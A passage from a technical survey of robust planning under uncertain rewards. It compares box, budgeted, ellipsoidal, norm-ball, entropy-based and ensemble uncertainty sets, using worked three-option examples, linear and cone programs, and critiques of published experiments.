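The robustness penalty is $\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\alpha(s,a)$, the average margin of error over the state-action pairs the policy visits. The same reward function is worst for every policy, so the robust problem is ordinary planning with $\hat r - \alpha$ in place of $\hat r$. Some deterministic policy is therefore optimal from every starting state. The upper ends of the intervals have no effect, so the possibility that an option is excellent does not raise its value.

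*Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2022) derives the same subtraction for dynamic programming and extends it to uncertain transitions. On random problems with 100 states and 20 actions, with both rewards and transitions uncertain, its method took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary planning, while a method based on linear programming took more than 16,000 times as long.

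Adding the same margin $\alpha$ to every reward as a precaution lowers the guarantee but does not change the robust policy. The weights sum to one, so every policy has the same penalty $\alpha$ and the ranking of policies stays the same. If C also had a margin of 0.6 in the three-option example, the lower bounds would be 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and $-0.1$ for C. The robust policy would still play A, as it would with any other equal margins. Tasks that end are again an exception, because equal margins favour policies that finish early.

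With the example's actual margins, the lower bounds are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, so the robust policy plays C. If A and B share a margin $w$, the policy switches abruptly from A to C as $w$ rises past 0.5.

Margins are awkward to define from comparison data because the designer has to fix the zero level before any single reward can have an interval. Suppose C has no margin only because the designer set its reward to 0.5 and measured A and B against it. If the designer instead sets A's reward to 1.0 and keeps the same limits on the differences, A has no margin, B has a margin of 1.2 and C has a margin of 0.6. The lower bounds are then 1.0, $-0.3$ and $-0.1$, and the robust policy plays A. Fixing one option's reward has the same effect as scoring policies by their worst-case gain over that option. A box over rewards therefore makes most sense when the designer has such a baseline in mind, or when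 the zero level has its own meaning.

### Every error at its worst at once

At the worst point of a box, every reward is as low as its interval allows. Mannor and colleagues object that this rarely happens in practice. The box is overconservative mainly because it doesn't reduce a policy's penalty for spreading its choices. Suppose 25 options have independent errors with mean zero and the same standard deviation. If a policy divides its choices evenly among them, the standard deviation of its average error is one-fifth as large. But if the margins are equal, its box penalty is the same as for a policy that always plays one option. In the example with A and B, an even mixture has a penalty of 0.6, the same as A alone.

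This caution is sometimes right. If the people who compared the options all favoured a confident tone, and A and B both have one, both estimates could be 0.6 too high for the same reason. The worst case for every policy is the lowest corner of the box, where all the rewards are at their lower ends. Any smaller set inside the box that contains this corner therefore gives every policy the same penalty as the whole box. So the designer has to judge whether all the rewards could plausibly be at their lower ends together.

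### A box over feature weights

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the designer can put the intervals on the weights instead. Let $w_j$ be the margin of error for weight $j$, and let $\bar\phi_j(\mu)$ be the policy's average value of feature $j$. The adversary lowers the weight if this average is positive and raises it if the average is negative, so the penalty is

$$\sum_j w_j\,\big|\bar\phi_j(\mu)\big| .$$

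Unlike occupancy weights, average features can be negative. The worst weights therefore depend on the policy, and a policy can reduce its penalty by balancing positive values of a feature against negative ones. If no feature is ever negative, this balancing is impossible, and the problem is again ordinary planning with every weight at the lower end of its interval.

The absolute values make the penalty nonlinear, but one new variable $z_j$ for each feature turns the problem back into a linear program:

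$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{Q},\,z}\ \langle\mu,\hat r\rangle - \sum_j w_j z_j \quad\text{subject to } -z_j \le \bar\phi_j(\mu) \le z_j .$$

At the optimum, $z_j$ equals $|\bar\phi_j(\mu)|$ wherever $w_j$ is positive, because a larger value would lower the objective. This formulation adds only 12 variables and 24 constraints to the dementia-care model, which has 12 unknown parameters.

Suppose two features generate the errors in the three-option example. The first is 1 for both A and B. The second is 1 for A and $-1$ for B. Both are 0 for C, and each weight may be off by up to 0.3. A's error is the sum of the two weight errors and B's is their difference, so each reward can still be off by 0.6. The penalty, however, is now

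$$0.3\,(p_A + p_B) + 0.3\,|p_A - p_B| = 0.6\,\max(p_A, p_B).$$

An even mixture of A and B has a penalty of 0.3 and a worst-case return of 0.65, which is better than C's 0.5. A's reward can fall by the full 0.6 only if both weights are at their lower ends, and in that case the two errors cancel for B.

This result depends on how the designer wrote the features. If A and B each have their own separate feature, and each weight has a margin of 0.6, the box over weights is the same as the original box over rewards, and the robust policy plays C. Each reward has the same range of error in both versions. A designer should therefore have some reason to think the errors in those particular weights are independent before relying on a box over them.

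### Norm balls within each state

An intermediate choice is to couple the errors of different actions in the same state and leave different states independent. The usual version limits the errors in state $s$ to a ball of radius $\alpha_s$ in some $p$-norm, which is the $p$-th root of the sum of the $p$-th powers of their sizes. The largest loss that such a ball allows is its radius times the dual norm of the action probabilities, so the penalty is

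$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,\alpha_s\,\lVert \pi_s\rVert_q , \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1,$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the share of time the policy spends in state $s$ and $\pi_s$ is its list of action probabilities there.

The norm of $\pi_s$ measures how concentrated the policy's choices are. It equals 1 if the policy always takes the same action and $n^{-1/p}$ if it divides its choices evenly among $n$ actions. With the Euclidean norm ($p=2$) and four actions, dividing choices evenly gives half the penalty of always taking the same action. Adding a penalty of this kind to the objective is called policy regularisation, and the theorem of Derman and colleagues shows that it is exactly equivalent to planning against these balls.

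The equivalence also saves computation, because the planner no longer has to search for the worst reward at each step. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023), the extended version of the work, reports a test on a maze of 25 squares, with a separate uncertainty set for each state-action pair and uncertain transitions. Evaluating one policy took 0.02 seconds with the regularised formula and 54.8 seconds with a method that solved a minimisation problem at every step.

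Kumar and colleagues worked out what the best policy looks like. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the nominal reward of an action plus the discounted robust value of what follows. The robust value $v(s)$ of the state acts as a threshold, and it solves

$$\sum_{a:\,Q(s,a) > v(s)} \big(Q(s,a) - v(s)\big)^p = \alpha_s^p .$$

The policy never takes actions below the threshold, and it takes each of the others with probability proportional to $(Q(s,a)-v(s))^{p-1}$. The common softmax rule, by contrast, gives every action a positive probability.

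| Limit on the errors in a state | What the penalty measures | Robust choice of action |
|---|---|---|
| Their sizes sum to at most $\alpha_s$ ($p=1$) | Largest action probability | Equal chances for a few of the best actions |
| Their Euclidean length is at most $\alpha_s$ ($p=2$) | Euclidean length of the probabilities | Chances in proportion to the distance above the threshold |
| Each is at most $\alpha_s$ ($p=\infty$) | Total probability, always 1 | The single best action |

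The last row is a box with equal margins within each state, so the margins don't affect the choice between actions with the same consequences. The policy may still avoid states where the margins are wide. For the first row, suppose A, B and C are all uncertain and their absolute errors sum to at most 0.6. Dividing the choices evenly among the best $k$ options reduces the worst-case loss to $0.6/k$. The worst-case return is 0.4 for A alone, 0.65 for A and B, and 0.6 for all three, so the robust policy mixes only A and B.

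The most widely used regularisers are not norms, but Derman and colleagues found reward sets that reproduce them too. In each set, the error in an action's reward has a lower limit but no upper limit.

| Regulariser | Penalty in state $s$ | Lowest possible error for action $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | $\sum_a \pi_s(a)\ln \pi_s(a)$ | $\ln\big(1/\pi_s(a)\big)$ |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence from a distribution $d$ | $\sum_a \pi_s(a)\ln\big(\pi_s(a)/d(a)\big)$ | $\ln\big(d(a)/\pi_s(a)\big)$ |
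| Tsallis entropy | $\tfrac12\big(\lVert\pi_s\rVert_2^2 - 1\big)$ | $\tfrac12\big(1-\pi_s(a)\big)$ |

These sets look like boxes, yet the best policy under them can randomise, because the intervals move with the policy. A designer can't read them as a description of which rewards are possible, since the true reward does not depend on the policy's probabilities. For Shannon entropy, however, combining the intervals of all policies gives one fixed set, the errors $u$ with $\sum_a e^{-u(a)} \le 1$. The worst error in this set is again $\ln(1/\pi_s(a))$ for each action. If every state has $n$ actions, subtracting the constant $\ln n$ from every error changes no decision in a task that never ends, and the condition becomes

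$$\frac1n\sum_a e^{-u(a)} \le 1 .$$

This set includes the nominal reward. Within it, the errors in a state can't average less than zero, so one action's reward can fall only if another's rises. An entropy term therefore protects against mistakes about which action in a state is best, but not against a flaw that makes every reward in the state too high.

State-wise sets still allow the reward to take its worst value in every state at once. A designer can also end up with a state-wise set by accident, because the standard dynamic-programming method for robust problems finds the worst reward separately in each state. Gadot and colleagues prove that if the errors of different states are coupled, this method solves the problem for the smallest state-wise set that contains the real set. In Grand-Clément's two-state problem with one unknown $t$, the method uses $t=1$ in $s_0$ and $t=0$ in $s_1$,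 even though $t$ has a single value. It therefore recommends action 1 in both states and misses the gain from randomising in $s_1$.

Gadot and colleagues compared two methods by training policies on a small problem and testing them on 1,000 reward tables with correlated random errors. One method assumed a Euclidean ball of the same radius in every state, and the other assumed a single ball over the whole table. The single ball gave better average returns over the worst 5% of outcomes and was less sensitive to the choice of radius. However, the state-wise set is much larger at any given radius, so the comparison reflects size as well as shape.

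### A budget for errors

A designer can keep the intervals and limit how many rewards go wrong together. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024), in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, trace this idea to the budgeted uncertainty of Bertsimas and Sim, which inspired Mannor and colleagues' model. Number the uncertain rewards $i = 1, 2, \dots$ and give the adversary a budget $\Gamma$:

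$$\mathcal{U}_\Gamma = \Big\{\, u : |u_i| \le \alpha_i \ \text{for every } i, \quad \sum_i \frac{|u_i|}{\alpha_i} \le \Gamma \,\Big\}.$$

An error of the full margin uses one unit of the budget, and an error of half the margin uses half a unit. A budget of zero gives the nominal problem, and a budget equal to the number of uncertain rewards gives the full box. For a whole-number budget $\Gamma$, letting the adversary spread the budget over many partial errors has the same effect as letting it change at most $\Gamma$ rewards, because the two sets have the same convex hull.

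To find the penalty when $\Gamma$ is a whole number, rank the rewards by $\alpha_i\mu_i$, the loss if reward $i$ falls by its full margin, and add up the $\Gamma$ largest. Linear-programming duality turns this ranking into constraints, so the robust problem is

$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{Q},\ \lambda,\nu\ge 0}\ \langle\mu,\hat r\rangle - \Gamma\lambda - \sum_i \nu_i \quad\text{subject to } \lambda+\nu_i \ge \alpha_i\mu_i \ \text{for every } i .$$

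The variable $\lambda$ is a cut-off, and $\nu_i$ is the amount by which loss $i$ exceeds it. If the budget $\Gamma$ is a whole number and $\lambda$ equals the $\Gamma$-th largest loss, then $\Gamma\lambda+\sum_i\nu_i$ is the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest losses. Compared with ordinary planning, the program needs one extra variable for each uncertain reward and one for the cut-off. Mannor and colleagues count states rather than single rewards, so the total loss in each state replaces $\alpha_i\mu_i$.

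With $\Gamma = 1$, the penalty in the three-option example is $0.6\max(p_A,p_B)$, the same as for the box over two feature weights. Starting from an even mixture of A and B, moving probability from B to A raises the nominal return by 0.1 per unit moved but raises the penalty by 0.6, while moving it from A to B lowers the return and raises the penalty. The robust policy therefore mixes A and B equally and guarantees 0.65. More generally, it plays A alone when the budget $\Gamma$ is below $\tfrac16$, mixes A and B equally between $\tfrac16$ and 1.5, and plays C above 1.5.

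Mannor and colleagues also show how to choose a budget if states go wrong independently. Let $m$ be the expected number of states that deviate from their estimates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the actual number is at most

$$m + \tfrac13\ln(1/\delta)\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18\,m}{\ln(1/\delta)}}\right).$$

If each of 100 states has a 5% chance of deviating, then $m=5$, and with 95% probability no more than 11 states deviate. For 10,000 such states, the limit is 555, or less than 6% of them. A full box would guard against all 10,000 deviating at once.

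Independence is a strong assumption for rewards learned from people, who may share biases. A flaw shared by A and B, like the one missing from the feature list earlier, would invalidate the even mixture's guarantee of 0.65. A budget is safest when each unit corresponds to a separate cause of error, such as a different group of raters, rather than to a single reward.

The reported evidence for budgets comes from simulations by Mannor and colleagues of a shop that orders stock daily for 100 days. The shop usually has about ten customers a day, but occasionally has a rush of twenty. They ran 100,000 simulations for each of three rush probabilities. With a budget near the expected number of rushes, the policy did about as well as one computed from the true rush probability. The nominal policy and the policy that allowed for a rush every day both did worse. However, this is a different kind of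 problem, because rushes affected transitions as well as rewards, and the shop could see each rush and adjust.

That version of the model can be solved by adding the remaining budget to the state and applying dynamic programming, even when transitions are uncertain. *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2016) later extended this method to other sets in which a few possible conditions summarise how earlier errors limit later ones. A planner who never sees the true reward can't track the remaining budget and needs the linear program instead.

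The linear program may return a randomised policy, which some applications can't accept. Wu and colleagues mention driverless cars, which must behave predictably for pedestrians and reproducibly for safety certification, and factories whose layout is hard to change. In the three-option example with a budget of 1, a planner who must commit to one option gets no benefit from the budget. A's reward can still fall to 0.4 and B's to 0.3, so the best choice is C, as with the full box.

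In larger problems a deterministic policy can still spread its visits over several states, but finding the best one is NP-hard even if only one reward can fail and the process lasts two steps. Wu and colleagues prove this with a process that moves at random to one of $3n$ states, from each of which the policy picks one of $n$ destinations. Each destination has a reward of 1, but any one of these rewards might be 0 instead. No policy can guarantee more than $1 - 1/n$, and reaching that value requires sending an equal share of visits to each destination. Deciding whether a deterministic policy can do so amounts to deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into groups with equal sums, a well-known hard problem. For the two-step case, Wu and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that secures nearly a fifth of the best deterministic guarantee. For longer processes and larger budgets, no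 efficient algorithm can secure any fixed fraction unless P = NP.

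## Ellipsoids and other coupled sets

A budget limits how many rewards go wrong, but it ignores which errors tend to occur together. If raters who overrate A also tend to overrate B, a designer can record this in a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Its diagonal holds the variance $\sigma_i^2$ of each reward's error, and its other entries describe how strongly pairs of errors move together. An ellipsoidal set of radius $\kappa$ is then

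$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, \hat r + \kappa\,\Sigma^{1/2} z : \lVert z\rVert_2 \le 1 \,\}.$$

If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the ellipsoid is the set of reward vectors $r$ with $(r-\hat r)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(r-\hat r) \le \kappa^2$. The form with $z$ also works when some rewards, such as option C's, have no error. Each reward on its own can move by up to $\kappa\sigma_i$ in either direction, so the ellipsoid touches every side of a box with those margins but excludes the corners.

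A statistical reason to use ellipsoids is that, when data are plentiful, ellipsoids around a maximum-likelihood estimate are the smallest possible confidence sets (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023, *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*). The paper discusses transition probabilities, but the argument also applies to rewards fitted by maximum likelihood, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

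### The penalty is a standard deviation

The penalty follows from the definition in one line:

$$\sigma_{\mathcal{U}}(-\mu) = \max_{\lVert z\rVert_2\le 1} \langle -\mu,\ \kappa\,\Sigma^{1/2}z\rangle = \kappa\,\lVert \Sigma^{1/2}\mu\rVert_2 = \kappa\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma\,\mu}.$$

The second step holds because a unit vector has the largest inner product with another vector when the two point the same way. If the reward errors were random with covariance $\Sigma$, the policy's return would have variance $\mu^\top\Sigma\,\mu$, so the robustness penalty would equal $\kappa$ standard deviations of the return.

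The worst reward in the set is

$$r = \hat r - \kappa\,\frac{\Sigma\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma\,\mu}}.$$

Each reward falls in proportion to the covariance between its own error and the policy's return.

To find the robust policy, one more variable $t$ takes the place of the square root:

$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{Q},\ t}\ \langle\mu,\hat r\rangle - \kappa\, t \quad\text{subject to } \lVert\Sigma^{1/2}\mu\rVert_2 \le t .$$

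This is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that commercial solvers handle efficiently. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (Ruan, Chen and Ho, 2023) credits Delage and Mannor with deriving the same program in 2010 from a different question. Delage and Mannor assumed that the rewards follow a known Gaussian distribution and looked for the policy that reaches the highest return with a chosen probability. For a probability of 95%, the radius is 1.645. The 95% applies to the chosen policy's return, and the ellipsoid is less likely than that to contain the whole true reward vector when more than one reward is uncertain.

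### Independent errors, correlated errors

Suppose a policy divides its time evenly among $n$ options whose errors all have standard deviation $\sigma$, and every pair of errors has correlation $c \ge 0$. Its penalty is

$$\kappa\,\sigma\,\sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{n}} .$$

With independent errors ($c=0$), spreading across $n$ options shrinks the penalty in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, because overestimates of some options partly cancel underestimates of others. Errors the options share don't cancel, so at a correlation of 0.25 the penalty never falls below half its original size, however many options there are. At 0.9, spreading can remove at most about 5% of it.

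In the three-option example, let the errors of A and B have standard deviation 0.6 and let the radius be one, so that each reward can still be off by up to 0.6. A policy that plays A with probability $q$ and B otherwise has a worst-case return of

$$q + 0.9(1-q) - 0.6\sqrt{q^2 + (1-q)^2 + 2c\,q(1-q)} .$$

With independent errors, the best policy plays A 56% of the time and B 44%. Its nominal return is 0.96 and its penalty is 0.43, so its guaranteed return is 0.53, slightly more than C's 0.50. The penalty is smallest at the even split but nearly flat around it, so a small shift towards the better option barely increases it. Under a budget of one error, the penalty has a sharp corner at the even split, and the robust policy is exactly that split.

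| Correlation between the errors of A and B | Best division between A and B | Its worst-case return | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 53% A, 47% B | 0.65 | That mixture |
| 0 | 56% A, 44% B | 0.53 | That mixture |
| 0.5 | 65% A, 35% B | 0.44 | C |
| 0.9 | A alone | 0.40 | C |

The robust policy switches to C at a correlation of only about 0.14 or, if errors are independent, when the radius passes 1.07. The case for mixing A and B is therefore fragile in this example, and assuming independence without checking is risky. If the correlation is actually 0.9, the 56–44 mixture has a worst-case return of 0.37, well below the 0.53 calculated under independence.

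How much a covariance matrix helps also depends on how unequal the variances are. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) and a related paper on language models both use $\Sigma$ to measure and limit how far a policy can move from an initial one. In the first paper, accounting for reward variance made the variance of the return 16 times smaller when the rewards' variances differed widely, but only 1.5 times smaller when they differed little. In a three-option example from *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), where the initial policy chooses evenly among the options, a new policy that ignores the variances has a 39% chance of doing worse than the initial one, compared with 0.15% for a policy that uses them.

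Uncertainty about the zero level of the reward can change the robust policy. Suppose a designer represents this uncertainty by adding a shared error with standard deviation 1 to all three rewards. This adds 1 to every entry of $\Sigma$ and, since the weights sum to one, 1 to the variance of every policy's return. The penalty is the square root of the variance, so the penalties rise by different amounts. C's penalty rises from 0 to 1, while A's rises only from 0.60 to 1.17. If the separate errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.9, the robust policy changes from C to A.

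This happens because a single radius limits all the errors jointly. The adversary uses most of it on the shared error, which hurts every policy equally, and has little left for the errors that distinguish A from C. The designer can avoid the problem by leaving the shared constant out of $\Sigma$, by giving it a separate interval, which adds the same amount to every penalty, or by scoring policies against a baseline.

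### Norm balls over the whole reward table

A designer with no covariance estimate can still couple the errors by putting one norm ball around the entire reward table. Gadot and colleagues study the sets

$$\mathcal{R}_p = \{\, r : \lVert r - \hat r\rVert_p \le \alpha \,\},$$

which use the same norms as the state-wise balls but have a single radius for all states together. For a policy with occupancy measure $\mu$, the worst reward is

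$$r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\lVert\mu\rVert_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

and the penalty is $\alpha\,\lVert\mu\rVert_q$. Both follow from Hölder's inequality, which bounds an inner product by the product of the two dual norms. Gadot and colleagues call the penalty frequency regularisation, because it depends on how often the policy visits each state-action pair. A policy that concentrates its visits has a larger norm and so faces a stronger adversary.

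| Norm that limits the errors | Worst case | Penalty | Penalty if visits spread evenly over 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p=\infty$ | Every reward falls by $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |
| $p=2$ | Each reward falls in proportion to its share of visits | $\alpha\lVert\mu\rVert_2$ | $\alpha/10$ |
| $p=1$ | The most-visited pair takes the whole fall | $\alpha\max\mu(s,a)$ | $\alpha/100$ |

The infinity-norm ball is a box with equal margins, so the robust policy is the nominal policy. The 2-norm ball is the ellipsoid for independent errors of equal size, and any evening-out of visits lowers the worst-case loss. The 1-norm ball limits the total error, all of which can fall on one reward, so the planner can lower the worst-case loss only by visiting its most-visited pair less often. In the three-option example, with the balls restricted to A and B and the radius set at 0.6, the 1-norm gives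 an even mixture with a guarantee of 0.65, the 2-norm gives the 56–44 mixture with 0.53, and the infinity-norm gives C with 0.50. Either reward can fall by 0.6 in all three sets, which differ only in how far both can fall together.

Spreading visits over different states does not reduce the penalty under state-wise balls. If a deterministic policy divides its time evenly among 100 states, a Euclidean ball of radius $\alpha$ in each state gives it a penalty of $\alpha$, the same as for a policy that never leaves one state. A single Euclidean ball of radius $\alpha$ over the whole reward table reduces that penalty to $\alpha/10$.

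How much a policy's penalty falls when it spreads its visits depends on how the designer has divided the world into states. If one state is split into 100 near-identical copies, a policy that used to spend all its time there now spreads its visits evenly over 100 state-action pairs, and its 2-norm penalty falls tenfold. The real uncertainty hasn't changed, because the copies would share any error. Gadot and colleagues also allow weighted norms, in which each pair has its own scale of error. Weights can't represent a shared error, but a covariance matrix can, by giving the copies' errors a correlation of one.

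Ruan and colleagues derive the same penalty for a random reward whose distribution is uncertain. Their planner plans for the worst distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of an estimated one, where the distance is the least average movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other. The expected return depends only on the mean reward, and the possible means form a norm ball, so the penalty is again the radius times the dual norm of the occupancy measure. Planning is therefore no harder when the reward's distribution is uncertain than when the reward is fixed but uncertain.

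Entropy provides a smooth alternative to the norms. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, extend the link between entropy and robustness from the policy's action probabilities to its visits. For $N$ state-action pairs, the errors $u$ that satisfy

$$\frac1N\sum_{s,a} e^{-u(s,a)/\tau} \le e^{\epsilon/\tau}$$

give a penalty of $\epsilon + \tau\,\big(\ln N - H(\mu)\big)$, where $H(\mu) = -\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\ln\mu(s,a)$ is the entropy of the occupancy measure. The temperature $\tau$ changes the shape. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the only limit is that no reward falls by more than $\epsilon$, and the robust policy is the nominal one. As $\tau$ grows, the condition comes to limit only the average fall, so one reward can fall very far if others rise. The robust policy then spreads its visits as evenly as the environment allows.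 A designer who turns up an entropy bonus is therefore changing both the size and the shape of the implied set.

### The standard recursion solves a different problem

The usual way to solve a robust decision problem is to apply the robust Bellman recursion until the values settle:

$$v(s) \leftarrow \max_{\pi_s}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \sum_a \pi_s(a)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

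The recursion takes the minimum separately in each state's update, so the adversary can use a different reward table in each state. On a coupled set, the recursion therefore returns the solution for the larger rectangular set that contains that set.

The three-option example shows the effect when A, B and C are rooms. The agent starts in a hallway with a known reward of zero, picks a room and stays there permanently. The possible errors in the rewards of A and B again form the ellipse of radius one with independent errors. The correct robust policy randomises once in the hallway, choosing A with probability 56% and B with probability 44%. The recursion, however, works out each room's worst value separately, which replaces the ellipse with the box around it. It lowers the rewards of A and B by 0.6 each, even though the ellipse does not allow both reductions at once. This leaves rewards of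 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.5 for C, so the recursion chooses C.

Replacing a coupled set with a rectangular one can enlarge it greatly when there are many states. For a Euclidean ball of radius $\alpha$ over a table with 100 states, the rectangular set allows an error of length $\alpha$ in every state at once, for a total length of $10\alpha$. The recursion converges as reliably as it does for a set that was rectangular to begin with, so its convergence does not reveal the enlargement. The value it returns is a true guarantee but lower than necessary. The effect on the policy is a bigger problem, because the recursion does not account for the benefit of spreading visits across states.

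Li and colleagues describe the same failure for uncertain transitions. It is easier to avoid with uncertain rewards, because if the designer knows the transitions and the state space is small enough, the cone program gives the robust policy without recursion.

For larger problems, Gadot and colleagues use a policy gradient, which improves a policy through many small changes to its action probabilities. Each step first computes the current policy's occupancy measure and puts it into the formula for the worst reward. With that reward fixed, the ordinary Bellman recursion gives the policy's robust value, which takes about as much computation as evaluating a policy without any uncertainty. The step then adjusts the action probabilities in the direction that most increases the return under that reward. The worst reward changes as the policy changes, but by the envelope theorem this has no first-order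 effect on the gradient. The steps have to be small because switching fully to the best actions for the current worst reward could change the visit frequencies so much that this reward was no longer the worst one.

For any $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, Gadot and colleagues prove that the gap to the best worst-case return after $k$ steps is at most a constant divided by $k$. Cutting the guaranteed error by a factor of ten therefore takes ten times as many steps, compared with 10,000 times as many under the bound they cite for uncertain transitions. However, the constant increases with the number of states and actions. The proof also excludes $p=1$, because the largest visit frequency may not have a gradient at its sharp corners.

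### Experiments with coupled sets

Gadot and colleagues compared a single Euclidean ball with state-wise balls on random problems with 5, 10 or 15 states and five actions, and the single ball performed better. With 15 states and the same radius, the state-wise set allows error vectors almost four times as long as the single ball, so a fairer test would have matched the sizes or compared each method at its own best radius. The appendix also lists only one random seed for this experiment.

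A stronger benchmark was also available. The test rewards were Gaussian, and each policy's score was its average return over the worst 5% of draws, which in the Gaussian case equals the mean return minus 2.06 standard deviations. The best possible policy on this test is therefore the robust policy for an ellipsoid with the true covariance matrix and a radius of 2.06. Comparing the plain ball's policy with that one would have shown how much a designer loses by ignoring correlation, which would help in deciding whether to estimate a covariance matrix.

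The second set of experiments used two simulated control tasks, Mountain Car, in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, and Ant, in which a four-legged robot has to run forwards. Each task was run with ten random seeds. Gadot and colleagues added a penalty to the reward in each task. The penalty applied only within a certain range, which they varied in testing. In Mountain Car, it applied to accelerations of size up to 1 in training, and this limit varied from 0 to 2 in testing. In Ant, it applied when the robot was within 1 unit of the centre line in training, and this distance varied from 0 to 4 units in testing.

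They compared their method with PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and with domain randomisation, which trains on many randomly altered versions of the task. Their method did better than both when the test range was far from the training range, even though only domain randomisation trained on altered rewards. It also did better than PPO on the unaltered reward. Gadot and colleagues suggest that regularisation can improve average performance too, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gain under altered rewards comes from robustness.

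The algorithm also departs from the theory in continuous tasks, where it has to learn an estimate of the visit frequencies. The update printed in the paper moves the estimate for a state towards the discounted estimate for the next state, plus one if the state begins an episode. The flow constraints run in the opposite direction, since the time spent in a state depends on the states that lead to it. In a task that never returns to its starting states, the printed update would settle at zero for every later state. Unless the code differs from the paper, the Mountain Car and Ant results are weak evidence for the frequency penalty itself.

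Ashlag and colleagues separately tested whether spreading visits protects against reward errors. They trained agents to cross an empty grid to a goal in the far corner, then placed the goal at random. Over 25 seeds, agents trained with policy entropy found the goal more often than agents trained without regularisation. Adding state entropy, which rewards visiting a wide range of states, helped more, especially when the new goal was far from the old one. A 1-norm set describes this kind of change, where a large error is confined to a few states.

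The protection requires much more data than ordinary training. In a state space with $D$ dimensions, the error in a standard estimate of state entropy shrinks like $n^{-1/D}$ with $n$ sampled trajectories, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for the return. Halving the error in ten dimensions would take about 1,000 times as many trajectories, so practical methods measure entropy over a few chosen features. Using too few trajectories can reverse the effect. An agent that estimates its entropy from a single trajectory scores best by always taking the longest route to the goal, because that route visits the most states. In a robot task where an obstacle appeared after training, agents whose estimates used only a few trajectories could do worse than agents trained with policy entropy alone. Their performance in the original task hardly changed, so a designer who tested only on that task would miss the problem.

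None of these experiments used a reward learned from human comparisons, and none shows how to learn the radius from data. Gadot and colleagues set it to 0.005 for Mountain Car and 0.05 for Ant without explaining the choice, and they leave inferring it from trajectories to future work. They argue that a coupled set should make this easier because it has one radius to learn instead of one for each state. Ashlag and colleagues chose the strongest regularisation that reduced nominal performance by less than 5%, but this rule does not account for the likely size of the reward errors.

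## Sets built from a finite list of rewards

An ellipsoid needs a covariance matrix and a radius. A designer who has neither can use a list of plausible rewards instead. The list can be an ensemble of reward models trained for the same task with different random seeds or data, or a set of samples from a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability distribution over rewards given the data.

### One constraint for each reward

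For a list $r_1,\dots,r_N$, the robust problem is the linear program

$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{Q},\ t}\ t \quad\text{subject to } t \le \langle\mu, r_i\rangle \ \text{for } i=1,\dots,N .$$

The robust planning problem for a list of $N$ rewards has one more variable and $N$ more constraints than the ordinary planning problem. As with any set, replacing the list with its convex hull gives the same robust policy, because a policy's return under a weighted average of the rewards is never lower than its return under the worst reward in the list.

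A solver also reports a multiplier for each constraint, which is that member's weight in the hardest reward in the hull. The designer can therefore see which members determine the policy. Removing a member with zero weight leaves the guaranteed return unchanged. The length of the list also limits how much the policy has to randomise. In a corner solution, the number of state-action pairs used exceeds the number of states visited by at most $N-1$, so with five reward models there is a robust policy that randomises in at most four states.

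In the three-option example, suppose two reward models give these scores:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A policy that plays A with probability $q$ and B otherwise earns $0.5+0.9q$ under Model 1 and $1.3-0.7q$ under Model 2. Both returns equal 0.95 at $q=\tfrac12$. More weight on A lowers the return under Model 2, more weight on B lowers it under Model 1, and any weight on C lowers both. The robust policy therefore mixes A and B equally and guarantees 0.95. The hardest reward puts 44% of the weight on Model 1 and 56% on Model 2, under which A and B each earn 0.95.

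### Errors outside the list

The guarantee of 0.95 is surprisingly high, given that the models differ by 0.8 on both A and B. It is this high because two points span only a line, and along this line the errors of A and B cancel in an even mixture, as they did when a single feature was 1 for A and $-1$ for B. The guarantee would therefore be the same if the models were ten times as far apart.

As in that case, the set contains no reward under which A and B are both much worse than estimated. Adding a Model 3 that scores the options 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 fixes this. No mixture of A and B can then guarantee more than 0.4, so the robust policy chooses C. A designer who suspects that the models share a particular bias, such as a preference for confident answers, can subtract that bias from the average reward and add the result to the set. This adds one constraint.

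Larger problems allow many more such errors. The deviations of $N$ members from their average span at most $N-1$ dimensions, while the polytope of occupancy measures has 400 dimensions in a problem with 100 states and five actions. With five reward models, the planner can therefore change its policy in at least 396 independent directions without affecting how much the members disagree about the policy's return. Errors in those directions do not affect the penalty.

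### One minimum for the policy or one for each option

Many other methods first combine the list members' scores for each option, then plan with the combined score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for combining the scores. Applied to Models 1 and 2, these rules give the following scores.

| Combined score | A | B | C |
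|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Lowest | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average minus variance | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

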